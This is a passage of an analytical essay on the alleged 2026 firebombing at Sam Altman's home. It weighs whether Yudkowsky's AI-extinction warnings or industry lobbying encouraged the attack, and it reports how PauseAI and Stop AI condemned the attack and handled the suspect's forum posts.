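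Tan objects to this kind of answer. When a journalist asked Yudkowsky why he didn't attack data centers himself, Yudkowsky asked whether anyone who saw that headline would conclude that AI had been stopped. Tan points out that he didn't say violence was wrong, and calls his restraint "strategic, not moral". That is a fair description of the reply but not of the April essay, in which Yudkowsky says that people would be right to be frightened and offended by private violence, because nobody can live safely when they can't guess how many people around them might attack them. But his earlier remark that he would probably have bombed the Wuhan laboratory in secret, had he known what it might do, makes it harder to say that he would never make an exception.

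A practical reason against violence can reach the person the Dossier worries about, who has already decided that only results count, more easily than a moral one can. Tan reports that Moreno-Gama described himself as a consequentialist in a memoir for a college English class, and wrote that he gave little credence to intentions "if the results do not match". By that standard the alleged attack failed, because burning a gate does not slow AI training.

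The disadvantage of a practical argument against violence is that people can repeat it without being bound by it. In the January interview, the podcast's host asked the suspect whether it would be wise for someone to kill Altman. The suspect said no, because "it's not practical. It's not worth it." Asked more generally about violence to prevent harm from AI, he said that people should exhaust all peaceful mechanisms first, then had "no comment" on whether violence was warranted. This was about three months before the alleged attack, and it left open what should happen if peaceful mechanisms failed. If the allegations are true, the practical argument didn't stop him, although his lawyer's account of psychosis would explain that regardless of any weakness in the argument.

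Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful force and violence fills part of the gap. He requires lawful force to be predictable and to come from a short list of licensed sources. A private attacker could claim to meet the first requirement by announcing a rule. The document police found was headed "Your Last Warning", and its author could claim that anyone who stopped building AI would be safe. But a private attacker is not a licensed source. If one man may enforce his own rule about AI, others may enforce theirs about abortion or animal testing, and nobody could learn all the rules or obey them all at once.

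Yudkowsky's airstrike sentence described a world where politics had succeeded, with a ban in force and a coalition able to defend it, so it has no bearing on what to do if politics fails. He has answered the Dossier's question elsewhere. If the law never comes, he says, nothing unlawful would work in its place and everyone dies, which his 2023 note said he expected. Many readers will find that bleak, and some will doubt that anyone could hold this view calmly. But he points out that people who expected in 1945 that nuclear weapons would spread until somebody used them built a coalition against proliferation, which both the United States and the Soviet Union joined, and did not attack the owners of uranium mines to prove that they were worried.

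The premise that politics had failed was also doubtful in April 2026. On the day of the fire, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress. Yudkowsky says he told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers that a superintelligence could kill Americans from abroad, and that they then added a provision on chip exports. Someone who would kill because peaceful means are exhausted is relying on a forecast about politics as well as one about AI, and both would have to be right for the killing to be justified.

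If enough people come to believe that a few companies are about to kill their families, a small number may still turn violent, as a few opponents of abortion have done, even if violence doesn't logically follow from that belief. Solana predicted something like this in 2023. This possibility supports Weiss-Blatt's claim that the forecast could cause violence, but not Krishnan's claim that violence is its logical outcome.

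### Condemnations and counter-charges

The safety groups condemned the attack at once. PauseAI wished "safety and peace" to Altman and his family and called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for". *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as saying that violence and intimidation "have no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Stop AI said its current leaders were deeply committed to nonviolence. The Dossier's writer accepted that these statements were sincere but thought they did not resolve the logical problem.

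The groups also had to explain their contact with the suspect. PauseAI said that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. In December he wrote there that "it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban. He joined Stop AI's forum some months before the attack and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says it answered with a firm yes, and he then stopped posting.

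Tan says that the suspect held "six community roles" in PauseAI and that the group deleted his messages after the attack. On Discord, a role can be just a label on a user's account, so Tan's count doesn't contradict PauseAI's statement that the suspect had no position in the organization. According to The Decoder, PauseAI said a moderator began removing the messages as part of an ordinary ban and stopped on realizing that investigators might need them.

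Stop AI is in a weaker position, because OpenAI had locked down its offices the previous November over alleged threats by one of the group's co-founders. Elmore told Goldman that she had thrown both of Stop AI's founders out of PauseAI for wanting to break the law in their protests. Weiss-Blatt considers the lockdown a warning sign the movement ignored. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence, but says Elmore is "raising the stakes about doom".

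Mauro Lubrano, a University of Bath lecturer who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, warned against that kind of grouping. He told Goldman that people who want to destroy technology by force clearly differ from people who want regulation or a pause, but that the two are easy to conflate. He thinks it is wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups. He cites the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the nineteenth century. By his account, they objected to how factory owners introduced the machines and turned to violence after nobody listened. He recommends engaging with groups that oppose AI, because ignoring them can feed resentment at the margins.

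PauseAI and Stop AI make a similar claim about themselves. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do". Weiss-Blatt thinks the groups instead push frightened people toward violence. This case fits either account. Both forums rejected talk of violence, as responsible groups should, but the suspect went on writing on his own Substack, which had no moderators.

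Wright argues that nobody in the dispute, including Krishnan and Yudkowsky, is morally responsible for a crime they neither intended nor encouraged. But he thinks it is legitimate to ask which kinds of speech make such crimes more likely, and he points partly to Silicon Valley. His example is the podcast All-In, on which the investor Brad Gerstner praised Anthropic for holding back a model that could have wreaked havoc on the internet, and treated this as evidence that the industry needs little regulation. Gerstner's firm has billions of dollars in Anthropic and OpenAI. Wright also cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave $50 million to the anti-regulation network Leading the Future.

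Wright suggests that people who see wealthy investors win these arguments may conclude that the normal political channels are closed to them. He sees no reason to treat Yudkowsky's arguments as a bigger cause of the attack than the perception that men like Brockman are keeping those arguments from a fair hearing. The suspect's complaint about "a few insecure men at the top" who had already made the choice for everyone lends some support to this view. Wright's account is still a guess about what one man was thinking, as is Weiss-Blatt's, and the suspect's lawyer would put his client's illness ahead of both explanations.

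The charge that talk of extinction incites violence also applies to Altman, which the people who made it may not have wanted. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls that he wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Lehane said after the attack that putting such ideas "out there" has consequences, but Altman, his chief executive, had been expressing them publicly for more than ten years.
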